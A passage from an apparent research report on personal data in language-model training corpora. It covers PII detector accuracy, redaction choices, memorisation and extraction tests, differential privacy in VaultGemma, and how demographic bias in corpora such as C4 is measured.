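Detectors work best on identifiers with a regular format. Uppala reports that Privacy Filter had average F1 scores of 78% on emails and 76% on phone numbers, but 49% on addresses and 40% on names. de Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and names with many honorifics. People whose names were rare in the training data may therefore get less protection.

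Its accuracy also depends heavily on nearby words. In a test on short synthetic examples, de Bourcy and colleagues measured a recall of 92% for phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came first, 57% when it came afterwards and 32% when there was none. The Keller notice has a clue before the number ("parents can reach her on"), but a bare list of mobile numbers, like the dumps in C4, may not have one.

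Context helps in finding personal data that people have disguised. Some write "name [at] site [dot] com" to hide their email address from scrapers, and a pattern that requires an @ sign misses it. Privacy Filter had a recall of 98% on emails and web addresses written this way, but its precision was only 56%. Its recall was 67% on identifiers with the digits spelled out as words.

Tests of how well the filter works in different languages conflict. On synthetic text, de Bourcy and colleagues found F1 scores between 85% and 94% in most languages, including 89.5% in Russian. The lowest was 76%, in Hausa. Uppala tested names in MultiCoNER, a general name-recognition dataset, and got 40% in English, 5% in Italian, 4% in Farsi and 3% in Ukrainian. Many of the people in such text are public figures, whom OpenAI trained the filter to leave alone, so low scores there are partly intended. But that doesn't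 explain why Ukrainian scored so much lower than English. It is unclear how well the filter protects a private person in ordinary Ukrainian text.

Accuracy also depends on subject matter. Uppala found that the filter missed about half of the labelled spans in English financial documents. It detected formatted account numbers well but missed details in running prose, such as employers' names. Retraining for one domain is fairly easy. A standard multilingual model overtook Privacy Filter after training on about 500 labelled examples of English synthetic PII, and after 100 examples of customer-support text in French, German or Spanish. But a web corpus covers every domain, so its developer would need examples from a great many.

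The filter also masks text that identifies nobody, such as a product's launch date in a work email in OpenAI's demonstration. OpenAI says the filter is not an anonymisation tool or a certificate of legal compliance, and advises human review for medical, legal and financial text.

### A billion personal spans

If Privacy Filter did as well on a corpus with a billion personal spans as it does on the corrected benchmark, its recall of 98.08% means it would find 980.8 million of them and miss about 19 million. With a precision of 96.79%, it would flag 980.8 / 0.9679 ≈ 1,013.3 million spans in total, so it would also remove about 32.5 million harmless ones.

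This assumes that benchmark accuracy holds on web text, which seems unlikely, partly because benchmarks contain so much personal data. In the Russian benchmark that *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes, PII makes up 19.6% of all characters. If a fifth of the tokens in PII-Masking-300k are personal, the published figures imply that Privacy Filter wrongly flags about 0.8% of harmless tokens. In a corpus where only 1% of tokens are personal, the same error rate would reduce precision to about 55%. The filter would remove roughly 800 million harmless tokens for every billion personal ones.

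Recall may also be lower. On Nemotron-PII, another synthetic dataset, Uppala measured recall of 70.4%, which would mean missing 296 million of the billion spans. That test counts a span as missed if its boundaries are off by one character, so some of those spans would be partly masked.

### Drop, placeholder or pseudonym

Once a detector has marked a span, the developer can drop the whole document, insert a placeholder, or substitute a pseudonym, which is a realistic fake. Applied to the first sentence of the Keller notice, the options look like this:

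| Action | Result | Cost to the model's knowledge | Can someone still identify her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Nothing remains | The whole page, including the safety warning | Not from this page |
| Placeholder | "Dr [PERSON] runs the chemistry lab at Northfield School; parents can reach her on [PHONE]." | Who runs the lab | Yes, by looking up the school's staff |
| Pseudonym | "Dr Helen Brandt runs the chemistry lab at Northfield School; parents can reach her on 555-0199." | Who runs the lab, and the model learns a false fact | Yes, in the same way |

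Placeholders make text less natural. According to *CuratorKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for preparing post-training data, replacing "John Smith" with "[PERSON]" damages a document's structure and leads to worse question-answer pairs when a model generates them from the document. The toolkit substitutes fake personal details instead. A compromise is to replace every mention of one person with the same placeholder, such as PERSON_1, so that the reader can still follow who did what. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a comparison of detectors on CVs, uses this approach.

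Using the same pseudonym for a person throughout a corpus carries a privacy risk. If the nurse from the forum had one pseudonym in every post, anyone could still collect the posts and combine the clues in them. CuratorKIT therefore starts a new list of replacements for each sample.

Pseudonyms have an advantage when the detector misses a name. A reader can tell that a name left among placeholders is real, but can't pick it out among fake names. However, pseudonyms make false alarms more harmful. If the detector wrongly flags the name of a head of government, a placeholder only removes a fact from the training data, while a pseudonym introduces a false statement. Placeholders therefore seem safer for pretraining, where the model is supposed to learn facts about public people. Pseudonyms suit customer chats and similar text, where the model doesn't need to learn who was speaking.

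### What open corpora remove in practice

Most open corpora use much simpler methods than these. The table lists the methods their makers report. It includes FinePDFs, a corpus of 475 million PDFs that *EngGPT2* (2026) describes.

| Corpus or model | What the developers look for | What they do with it | What they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma, first version (2024) | Emails, phone numbers, IP addresses | Insert placeholders, or drop pages with six or more hits | Names, postal addresses, account numbers |
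| FineWeb (2024) | Emails, public IP addresses | Replace them | Names, phone numbers and the rest |
| FinePDFs | Emails, public IP addresses | Replace them | Names, phone numbers and the rest |
| German Commons (2025) | Emails, phone numbers, IP addresses, card numbers, IBANs (bank account numbers), web addresses | Replace them with generic values | Names, postal addresses |
| Apertus (2025) | Emails, IP addresses, IBANs | Insert markers | Names, phone numbers, and all PII in mathematics and code |
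| Olmo 3, PDFs only (2025) | Government IDs, logins, and personal details linked to an individual | Drop the document | Details in documents meant for the public |
| Beam (2026) | "Sensitive" PII | Scrub it | Not stated |

None of the pattern-based pipelines redacts names. The Keller notice, including its phone number, would go into training unchanged under the rules in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) or in *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model. The Apertus team also skipped mathematics and code, because patterns produce too many false positives there. *The German Commons* (2025) describes the widest list of identifiers, found with patterns and Presidio, but the list also omits names.

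The first Dolma corpus sensibly excluded any page with six or more matches for personal data, on the grounds that a page full of phone numbers and emails probably exposes other personal details too. *Dolma* (2024) reports that only 0.02% of Common Crawl documents had between one and five matches, and 0.001% had more. These figures are hard to reconcile with the millions of emails and phone numbers that Subramani and colleagues found in C4. Either Dolma's patterns missed a great deal or the percentages measure something narrower.

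Olmo 3's treatment of PDFs is the most careful of these. Ettinger and colleagues used one model to label personal details and another to label document type, then combined the labels by asking whether that type of document is meant for the public. Human annotators helped decide which types and details should count, and the resulting rules removed 4.9% of the PDFs. These rules come close to contextual integrity in a form that software can apply. But the model that detects PII processes only the first page, so it would miss a list of patients in an appendix. PDFs also supply only 14% of the training tokens, and the main account of how the team prepared its web pages mentions no step for personal data.

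Computing power is probably not what stops developers from using better detectors on web text. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. Running Privacy Filter over a corpus would therefore take (2 × 50 million) / (6 × 32 billion), or about 0.05%, of the computation needed to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on the same text. Small models use hardware less efficiently, and a developer would have to filter more text than ends up in the final mix, but even ten times that figure would be small compared with the computation for training.

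Timing is a better explanation for most of these corpora, though not for Beam, since Privacy Filter came out after their developers had finished. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI reports scrubbing sensitive PII from all of its pretraining data, but the passage does not specify the detector, the categories that count as sensitive, or the amount of text removed.

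## What models memorise and how far redaction prevents it

Names and phone numbers left in open corpora matter more if the finished model can reproduce them. Dr Keller's number could be in a corpus of six trillion tokens without any user of the model ever seeing it.

### Three ways to test for a memorised phone number

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, distinguish three kinds of memorisation by what the tester types into the model. Applied to the Keller notice, they look like this:

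| Kind | The tester's prompt | Counts as memorised if the output contains |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The words just before the number in the notice | 555-0142 |
| Associative | "The phone of Maria Keller is" | 555-0142 |
| Extractable | A general request for some phone numbers | Any real number from the corpus |

A verbatim test requires a copy of the training page. An associative test is closer to what a stranger who knows only a person's name could try. An extractable test simulates someone trying to get anybody's number. Terms vary, and some researchers call the verbatim kind "discoverable".

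Testers usually make the model pick its likeliest token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, and then search the output. This can miss things. Suppose the model gives the right digit a probability of 60% at six of the seven positions, but only 40% at the last, where a wrong digit gets 45%. Greedy decoding will never produce Dr Keller's number. Someone who samples from the model's probabilities instead will get it about once in 54 tries, because 0.6⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 0.019. A finer measure therefore adds up the log-probabilities of the target's tokens *s*₁, …, *sᵣ* after a prompt *p*:

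Σ log Pr(*sₜ* | *p*, *s*₁, …, *sₜ*₋₁)

### Early extraction results

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 could reproduce passages of their training data word for word, including personal details. Some of those passages had appeared in the data only once. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) summarises later findings that models memorise more when the data contain more copies of a text, when the model is larger, and when the tester supplies a longer prompt.

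In 2023, Nils Lukas and colleagues tested defences on fine-tuned models, including scrubbing, which means redacting personal details before training. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, personal data still leaked after scrubbing, and leakage increased with duplication and model size. Some leakage is to be expected because detectors miss some identifiers.

The effect of model size on memorisation is hard to interpret because a model can complete a name correctly without having memorised it. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, gave models the text that preded people's names in private discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. Before any training on those records, Google's Gemma 3 completed 4 names correctly at 1 billion parameters, 12 at 4 billion and 51 at 12 billion. The models had presumably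 never seen the records, so the larger ones were just better at guessing.

### How much of the leakage is guessing?

Luo and colleagues argue that guessing explains most reported leaks of personal data. If the prompt includes the name Maria Keller, a model can produce maria.keller@gmail.com without having seen the address. They therefore measure how much of the target the prompt already gives away. For a target *s* and a prompt *p*, the cue overlap is

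*c*(*s*, *p*) = LCS(*s*, *p*) / |*s*|

where LCS is the length of the longest common substring, meaning the longest unbroken run of characters that both contain, and |*s*| is the length of the target. Before comparing them, the team puts both in lower case and deletes spaces and punctuation. For an email address they drop the ending (such as ".com"), score the parts before and after the @ separately, and average the two scores in proportion to length.

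Take the invented address maria.keller@northfield.example and the prompt "The email of Maria Keller is". The first part becomes "mariakeller", 11 characters long, and the prompt contains all of it, so its overlap is 11/11 = 1. The second part is "northfield", which has 10 characters. The longest run it shares with the prompt is two characters ("th", for instance), so its overlap is 2/10 = 0.2. The overlap for the whole address is

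(11 × 1 + 10 × 0.2) / 21 ≈ 0.62

If her address were tulip58@postbox.example, neither part would share more than one character with the prompt, and the overlap would be 1/7, or about 0.14. A model that produced this address would almost certainly have memorised it. Luo and colleagues call recovery at low overlap "cue-resistant memorisation" and argue that only such recovery is good evidence of memorisation.

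The study tested three models on names, emails and phone numbers in 32 languages, taken from the models' web training corpus. In the verbatim test, the largest model reproduced about 1.1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. The average overlap between prompt and answer was 0.90 for the emails it got right and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers the figures were 0.85 and 0.18. In many of the phone number successes, the prompt already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed by one or two digits. In the associative test, about 0.06% of prompts produced the right email address, and roughly 80% of the recovered addresses were at Gmail. No prompt with below-average overlap (under 0.36) succeeded in any language.

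The best evidence for their view is a control test on 16,826 examples that were not in the training data. At each level of overlap, the models recovered these about as often as the examples they had trained on, so most of the recoveries did not depend on the address having been in the training data.

Recovery at low overlap was near zero, but some still occurred. In the verbatim test, the largest model reproduced a Belarusian email address with no overlap and an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20. When the team asked for lists of phone numbers, giving only a country code, the same model produced 2,074 real ones. Luo and colleagues consider this negligible because these made up only 0.28% of the numbers it generated, and many of the outputs belonged to no particular person. But the prompt contained almost no information about the numbers, so the model must have either memorised each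 match or produced it by chance, and it is unclear how many were chance.

The measure also can't detect memorisation of an address that is easy to guess. A model may well have memorised maria.keller@northfield.example, but the high overlap excludes it from the count. Excluding it is reasonable for estimating privacy risk, since a stranger could guess the address too.

A bigger limitation is that the team tested only older models, with between 560 million and 13 billion parameters, and only after pretraining. Newer models are often larger, and some developers, such as Olmo 3's, deliberately repeat their best sources. The results are therefore weak evidence about the largest current models, or about models that a company fine-tunes on its customers' messages.

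### Leaks after fine-tuning

Szep and colleagues studied that last case and concluded that simple prefix tests give only a lower bound on what a fine-tuned model has memorised. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the discharge summaries and prompted it with the text before each name. Its outputs contained 1,334 different names from the records. When the prompt described the task as data recovery and asked for the original continuation, the number rose to 17,725.

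However, the base model, which had not been trained on the records, produced 719 names with the plain prompt and 17,282 with the recovery prompt. The test counted a match with any name in the dataset, so a model that lists enough German names will match many patients and doctors by chance. When the test required the right name in the right place, the recovery prompt found two names and the plain prompt found one. The large increase therefore seems to come almost entirely from chance matches.

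In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) make a stronger case that ordinary tests miss real leaks. They added invented personal details to medical and legal conversations and fine-tuned models on them. Their attack, COVA, collects many complete candidates for a detail such as a date of birth, whereas greedy decoding would commit to one digit at a time. It then compares each candidate's likelihood after a prompt about the target person with its likelihood after a neutral prompt such as "The date of birth is". Common dates are likely after both prompts, so the comparison ranks them below dates that the model links to that person.

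COVA consistently recovered more than standard decoding did, and knowing a little about the target, such as their symptoms, could substantially improve its success. But the attacker needs to see the model's token probabilities, which ordinary chatbot users can't see.

These results don't really contradict Luo and colleagues, who left fine-tuning to future work. A pretraining corpus may mention a private person once among trillions of tokens, whereas a fine-tuning set is small and the model usually trains on it several times. Memorisation also depends on the type of data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, 2026) fine-tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on invented clinical notes. All three clearly memorised email addresses but largely failed to memorise phone numbers and patient IDs.

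### Repetition, and deduplication as a privacy measure

Noor and colleagues measured how many times a value must be repeated in training data before a model memorises it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set, each between one and 50 times, and trained four small models for three passes over the data. They then prompted each model with the text that came before each planted value. Two of the models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, reproduced at least half of the values that appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B reached that level only at 50 repetitions, and the fourth model never did. Guessing is a poor explanation for these results, because repeating an address doesn't make it easier to guess.

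If repetition causes memorisation, removing repeats should help protect personal data. Ordinary deduplication helps, but it would miss one person's address repeated across hundreds of otherwise different emails. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (Joshi and Smith, 2025) examined 10,000 messages from Enron, an American energy company whose internal email became public after it collapsed. One address appeared 879 times in those messages.

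They compared two remedies. One removed the message headers that contained repeated addresses. The other kept the first appearance of each address and replaced every later one with a realistic fake, so that kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org. Removing headers reduced the share of addresses that the team could extract by 69%, but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 24%. The fakes reduced extraction by 81% and raised perplexity by 6%. But these results are for email addresses in a corpus of emails. Fake names across a web corpus would have the usual drawback of pseudonyms in pretraining.

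Memorisation depends on more than repetition. In the hospital records, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues extracted it. Details in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the team trained it with a learning rate ten times as high. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more. A developer who removes repeats will probably lower the overall risk, but can't tell from the counts alone whose data is still exposed.

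### How one person's data affect another's privacy

Redaction treats each identifier separately, but Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that what a model memorises about one person can depend on data about others (*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*).

The researchers inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the result. They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training, gave each copy 25,000 short prompts taken at random from Common Crawl, and searched the output for the inserted addresses. They had checked beforehand that the original model did not produce these addresses.

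Some addresses became extractable right after the model trained on them, and later training erased some of these. Others became extractable only after the model had then trained on different text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses.

The data that came next in training affected whether these addresses became extractable. The team took four of them and repeated the relevant stretch of training seven times with fresh data. On average, an address became extractable in only about 36% of the runs. To find the cause, the team took the 177 cases of assisted memorisation from all their runs, removed the later training text that contained the names in those addresses, and trained again. All but 10 of the 177 addresses were no longer extractable.

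This is good evidence that overlapping names trigger the effect. For example, training on other people called John can make john.mccarthy@gmail.com extractable. Some of the 167 addresses might have disappeared anyway, since the experiment with fresh data shows that changing the data can easily cause this. But a simple statistical model based mainly on overlapping character sequences also predicted which addresses would become extractable, with 94% precision and 87% recall.

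Adding people's data had a similar effect. The team trained ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses, the second on those plus another 10%, and so on. When sampled, the model trained on all the addresses output up to about 7.5 times as many of the original 10% as the first model did, although those people's data had not changed. In 41 of 45 such comparisons between a smaller and a larger set, extraction was higher with the larger one.

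Part of this could be the guessing that Luo and colleagues describe. Enron's addresses follow a regular pattern, so a model that has seen more of them can construct more correct addresses from common first names and surnames. The random prompts contained little information about any particular address, but the model had learned the pattern from its training data.

Finally, the team simulated people opting out. They extracted all the addresses they could, deleted them from the data and retrained the model from its starting point. The same prompts then produced new addresses, and it took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the prompts produced none. Deleting a random 10% of addresses also exposed new ones. Because retraining involves some randomness, the team trained five models on the unchanged data as a control. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a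 deletion. The newly exposed addresses had been among the easiest for the original model to predict, which suggests they were already close to being extractable.

Adding data and removing data can both expose people. The experiments with added data suggest that redacting most of the addresses in a corpus lowers the risk for the addresses the detector misses. The deletion experiments suggest that removing only a few can shift the risk to other people. A developer who honours an erasure request by retraining should therefore test whether the new model reveals anyone's data, not just that of the person who asked.

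Suppressing personal data inside a trained model avoids retraining, but developers can easily overrate how well it works. Lee and colleagues tried it by altering internal features that seemed to encode personal data. Seventeen of 36 attempts looked successful by the usual measure, a drop in the probability the model assigns to the personal details. Only one still looked successful after the team added a second measure and compared each attempt with random changes of the same size.

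### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy takes a different approach. The developer does not look for personal data at all, but limits how much any one piece of training text can affect the model. Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single training example. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

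Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely that one example can make any result, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failures of that limit.

Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, is the best-known language model pretrained this way from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion, counting each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one example. Suppose the Keller notice falls within one sequence, and a model trained without it would produce her seven-digit number by luck once in ten million attempts. Since e² ≈ 7.4, a model trained with it would do so at most about 7.4 times in ten million.

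The developers achieve this by changing each training step. Normally a step averages the gradients *gᵢ*, which are the adjustments that each sequence in a batch calls for. In differentially private training, the developers first shrink any gradient longer than a limit *C* and then add random noise:

(1/*B*) × [ Σ *gᵢ* × min(1, *C*/‖*gᵢ*‖) + noise ]

where *B* is the number of sequences in the batch. The limit stops any sequence from having a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect it still has. Larger batches dilute the noise, so VaultGemma's developers used about 518,000 sequences per step. Over 100,000 steps, that comes to roughly 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the 13 trillion tokens in their dataset.

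### Why protecting a sequence does not protect a person

The guarantee weakens quickly when the same fact appears in several sequences, because the factor e^ε becomes e^(*k*ε) for *k* sequences. If nine sequences contain Dr Keller's number, the factor is e¹⁸, or about 66 million. Multiplying one in ten million by this factor gives a bound on the probability that is above 1, which rules nothing out.

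Nine sequences may come from fewer than nine web pages, because Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues sampled documents from some sources up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate example under the guarantee. A page sampled seven times would have a factor of e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, which allows a probability of 12%.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) acknowledge this in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, explaining that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They add that where data map clearly to users, protecting each user would be better than protecting each sequence. Most web text does not map clearly to users. Even a guarantee for each author would not cover Dr Keller, because the school wrote the notice. Szep and colleagues point out that differential privacy hides who contributed the data without taking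 account of whom the data are about.

These bounds describe the worst case, and actual results are often much better. Noor and colleagues found no extraction from any of their four models after fine-tuning with ε = 5, even for values that appeared 50 times. In their tests, shrinking the gradients without adding noise delayed extraction in some models but did not reliably prevent it. Google's team prompted VaultGemma with 50-token passages from about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some.

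### What differential privacy costs

VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Google's team describes the model as about as useful as an ordinary one from five years earlier. The largest gap is in general knowledge, which makes sense because many facts, like private information, appear only a few times in a corpus. The training procedure can distinguish a politician's birthday from a teacher's phone number only by how many sequences contain each.

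Models trained with differential privacy also make more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had VaultGemma, a differentially private model, and ordinary models write encyclopedia articles, then checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. VaultGemma did no better than a version of GPT-2 that predates the articles. They found that the noise added during training spreads probability over more candidate tokens, including wrong ones, so the model may write something false when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

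They also trained small models on invented facts. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. This looks like the same effect that Noor and colleagues observed, since noise that keeps a model from learning a phone number after 50 repetitions will also keep it from learning a fact. But the experiment probably overstates the problem for pretraining, because VaultGemma's very large batches let it learn at least some facts with an ε of 2.

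No larger model pretrained with differential privacy appears to have followed. Google's next public step was a conference talk on private fine-tuning, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026). Private fine-tuning takes far less computation than private pretraining and suits a hospital or bank that wants to protect its own records. It does not protect people in the pretraining corpus, whose details the model may already have memorised.

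### Traits a model can infer from ordinary text

Suppose the nurse from the forum writes: "Back from nights on the ward. Both girls were awake, so I sang them my grandmother's fado." A detector would flag nothing in this post, but a language model, or anyone who knows that fado is a Portuguese style of song, can infer that the writer probably works in a hospital, has two daughters and comes from a Portuguese family.

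Redacting the training data can't prevent this, because the model doesn't need to have seen the post before. It needs only general knowledge about hospitals and music, which no privacy filter would remove. The three tests for memorisation would not detect the problem either, since they look for strings that the model reproduces. Differential privacy is designed to leave such general patterns intact.

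A developer can do somewhat more for people whose posts are in the corpus. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) compares masking identifiers with rewriting the text to remove details that make a person distinctive. A rewritten post might read, "Back from a night shift. The children were awake, so I sang to them." This hides the ward, the daughters and the fado, but it also removes most of what made the post worth reading. Rewriting protects the nurse only from a model trained on the rewritten version. Anyone who finds her original post can still paste it into a chatbot and ask where the writer's family comes from.

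## How demographic bias in a corpus is measured

Dropping the nurse's forum posts to protect her privacy would also slightly change how the corpus represents women, immigrants and nurses. When researchers call a corpus biased, they can mean three different things:

| Kind of bias | The problem | An invented corpus with only this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | A group wrote too little of the text | An encyclopedia with fair, equally numerous biographies of women and men, nearly all by male editors |
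| Coverage | Too little text describes the group, or the text distorts it | A forum where half the members are women but nearly every thread is about male athletes |
| Association | The text ties the group to a trait or a job | Hospital novels, half of them by women and with as many heroines as heroes, in which every nurse is "she" and every surgeon is "he" |

Improving a corpus's coverage of a group does not necessarily increase that group's share of the authors. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that Wikipedia has a persistent gender imbalance among its editors, and that seven of the ten people its English edition mentions most are US presidents. The only woman among the ten is Queen Victoria. New biographies of women would improve the coverage, but the imbalance among editors would remain if the existing editors wrote them.

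Ziems and colleagues link these gaps to different harms. A model may work less well for people whose language is rare in the corpus, and it may stereotype people whom the corpus misrepresents. Measuring bias in a corpus does not by itself show how much of that bias reaches the finished model.

### Counting mentions, dialects and sentiment

The simplest way to measure coverage is to count mentions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, found the personal names in them, and looked these up in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The average sample had 128,025 mentions of people they could identify, and 21% of those mentions were of women. But Wikidata lists more men than women, and it mostly covers people of some public note, so the method misses people who have no entry.

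Authorship is harder to measure because few web pages identify their author, and fewer give the author's ethnicity. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) considered guessing an author's identity infeasible and ethically questionable, so they measured dialect instead. They used a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to 60 million tweets, using the tweets' locations and US census data. The model estimates the probability that each document is in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or another variety. When each document was labeled with its most probable variety, 97.8% of the documents in C4 were White-aligned, 0.07% were African American and 0.09% were Hispanic-aligned.

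Some authors describe themselves on their websites. For *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the owners' occupations, interests and locations. They left out race and gender because few such pages state them and software could easily infer them wrongly. This method avoids much of the guesswork about who wrote a text, but three quarters of the sites belong to organisations, and people who never write an "about" page are missing.

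Researchers measure the tone of coverage by counting positive and negative words near a group's name. In C4, Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2% of the sentiment-bearing words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles, so a developer's choice of sources can change the size of the gap.

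### Pointwise mutual information

The usual measure of association is pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a group *g* and a word *w*, it is

PMI(*g*, *w*) = log₂ [ *p*(*g*, *w*) / (*p*(*g*) × *p*(*w*)) ] = log₂ [ *p*(*g* | *w*) / *p*(*g*) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent. An equivalent form, log₂(p(word | context) / p(word)), is easier to calculate. Suppose "she" makes up 40% of the gendered pronouns in a corpus but 80% of those near "nurse". Its PMI with "nurse" is log₂(0.8 / 0.4) = 1, so "she" is twice as common near "nurse" as it is overall. For "he", the PMI is log₂(0.2 / 0.6), or about −1.58. The difference is about 2.58, and 2^2.58 ≈ 6, so an occurrence of "she" is six times as likely as an occurrence of "he" to be near "nurse".

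*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) argues that pointwise mutual information (PMI) is more transparent than measures based on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers a model learns for each word. A reader can trace a PMI value to counts of sentences in the corpus.

A high PMI isn't always a fault. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) gives the example of "pregnant", which should have a high PMI with women, whereas "intelligent" should ideally have a PMI near zero with every gender. "Nurse" is harder to judge. If 80% of nurses in a country are women, the invented corpus describes the profession accurately, and the developer has to decide whether the corpus should be accurate or balanced.

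PMI also doesn't measure coverage. If "she" made up only 5% of pronouns overall and 5% of those near every job, every PMI would be zero, although women would hardly appear in the corpus. PMI is erratic for rare words, too. If "glassblower" occurs near a pronoun only twice, both times "she", its PMI is log₂(1 / 0.4) ≈ 1.32, higher than the figure for "nurse".

### What the counts miss

Consider three invented sentences:

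- "The nurse told her that she could go home."
- "My uncle said women can't do physics, and then my sister won the physics prize."
- "A woman who can park! Alert the newspapers."

A program that counts the words near "nurse" may count two female pronouns that both refer to the patient. It also can't distinguish a sincere statement of prejudice from one that the writer quotes in order to reject, or one that the writer may be mocking. Sentiment counts have the same weakness, since a sympathetic report about the victims of a bombing contains many negative words.

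*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) relays a warning that word co-occurrence is likely to over-generalise in a varied dataset. For example, a PMI for all of Common Crawl averages the word associations in medical textbooks with those in pornography, so it doesn't accurately describe either.

Mistakes about identity may be the most serious problem, because many findings about authorship depend on a single dialect model. Research on African American Language provides the best check on that model.

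### African American Language in 12 corpora

African American Language (AAL), which Dodge and colleagues call African American English, is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. For example, "be" in "He be driving" marks a habit. Many but not all Black Americans speak AAL, as do some other people.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the tweet-based dialect model on 12 open corpora, sampling the largest ones. They counted a document as African American Language if that was its most likely label. The share was highest in RedPajama-v2, which is filtered relatively little, at roughly 0.18%. It was 0.12% in Dolma, about 0.07% in C4 and 0.007% in RedPajama, a corpus built to imitate the training data of Meta's first Llama model. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages and served as a baseline, had 0.0009%.

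The team then asked three native speakers with a background in linguistics to judge 1,054 of the C4 texts. The speakers found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts to which the model had given a probability of 50 to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it had given over 90%. The model was therefore least reliable where its probabilities were highest. Many of its mistakes were lists of search terms or of rappers' names.

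These rates, weighted by the number of documents in each band, suggest that about 42% of the C4 texts that scored above 50% actually contain AAL. The true share in C4 may therefore be even smaller than reported, although the model presumably also misses some AAL in documents it labels as something else.

Much of the AAL that does appear poorly represents how people speak. The speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and 70% of those did not seem to be written by a human. The rest included forum posts that exaggerated the dialect and social media posts by companies imitating it, such as "Ball out by clicking the link below." About 12% of the documents that the model labelled as AAL shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. A language model trained on C4 therefore learns AAL partly from advertisers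 and song lyrics.

Deas and colleagues also report that 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 reinforce stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a model to generate. These figures are much less reliable, and three other native speakers might well have given quite different ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the speakers' agreement was 0.62 on whether a native speaker wrote the text, 0.19 on appropriateness and −0.02 on stereotypes.

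### How filters came under suspicion

Some of this scarcity comes from the web itself and some from filtering. C4's makers deleted every page that contained any word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues found that this removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2% of the White-aligned ones. The dialect model makes errors, so some of the 42% were probably lists of search terms, but misclassification seems unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

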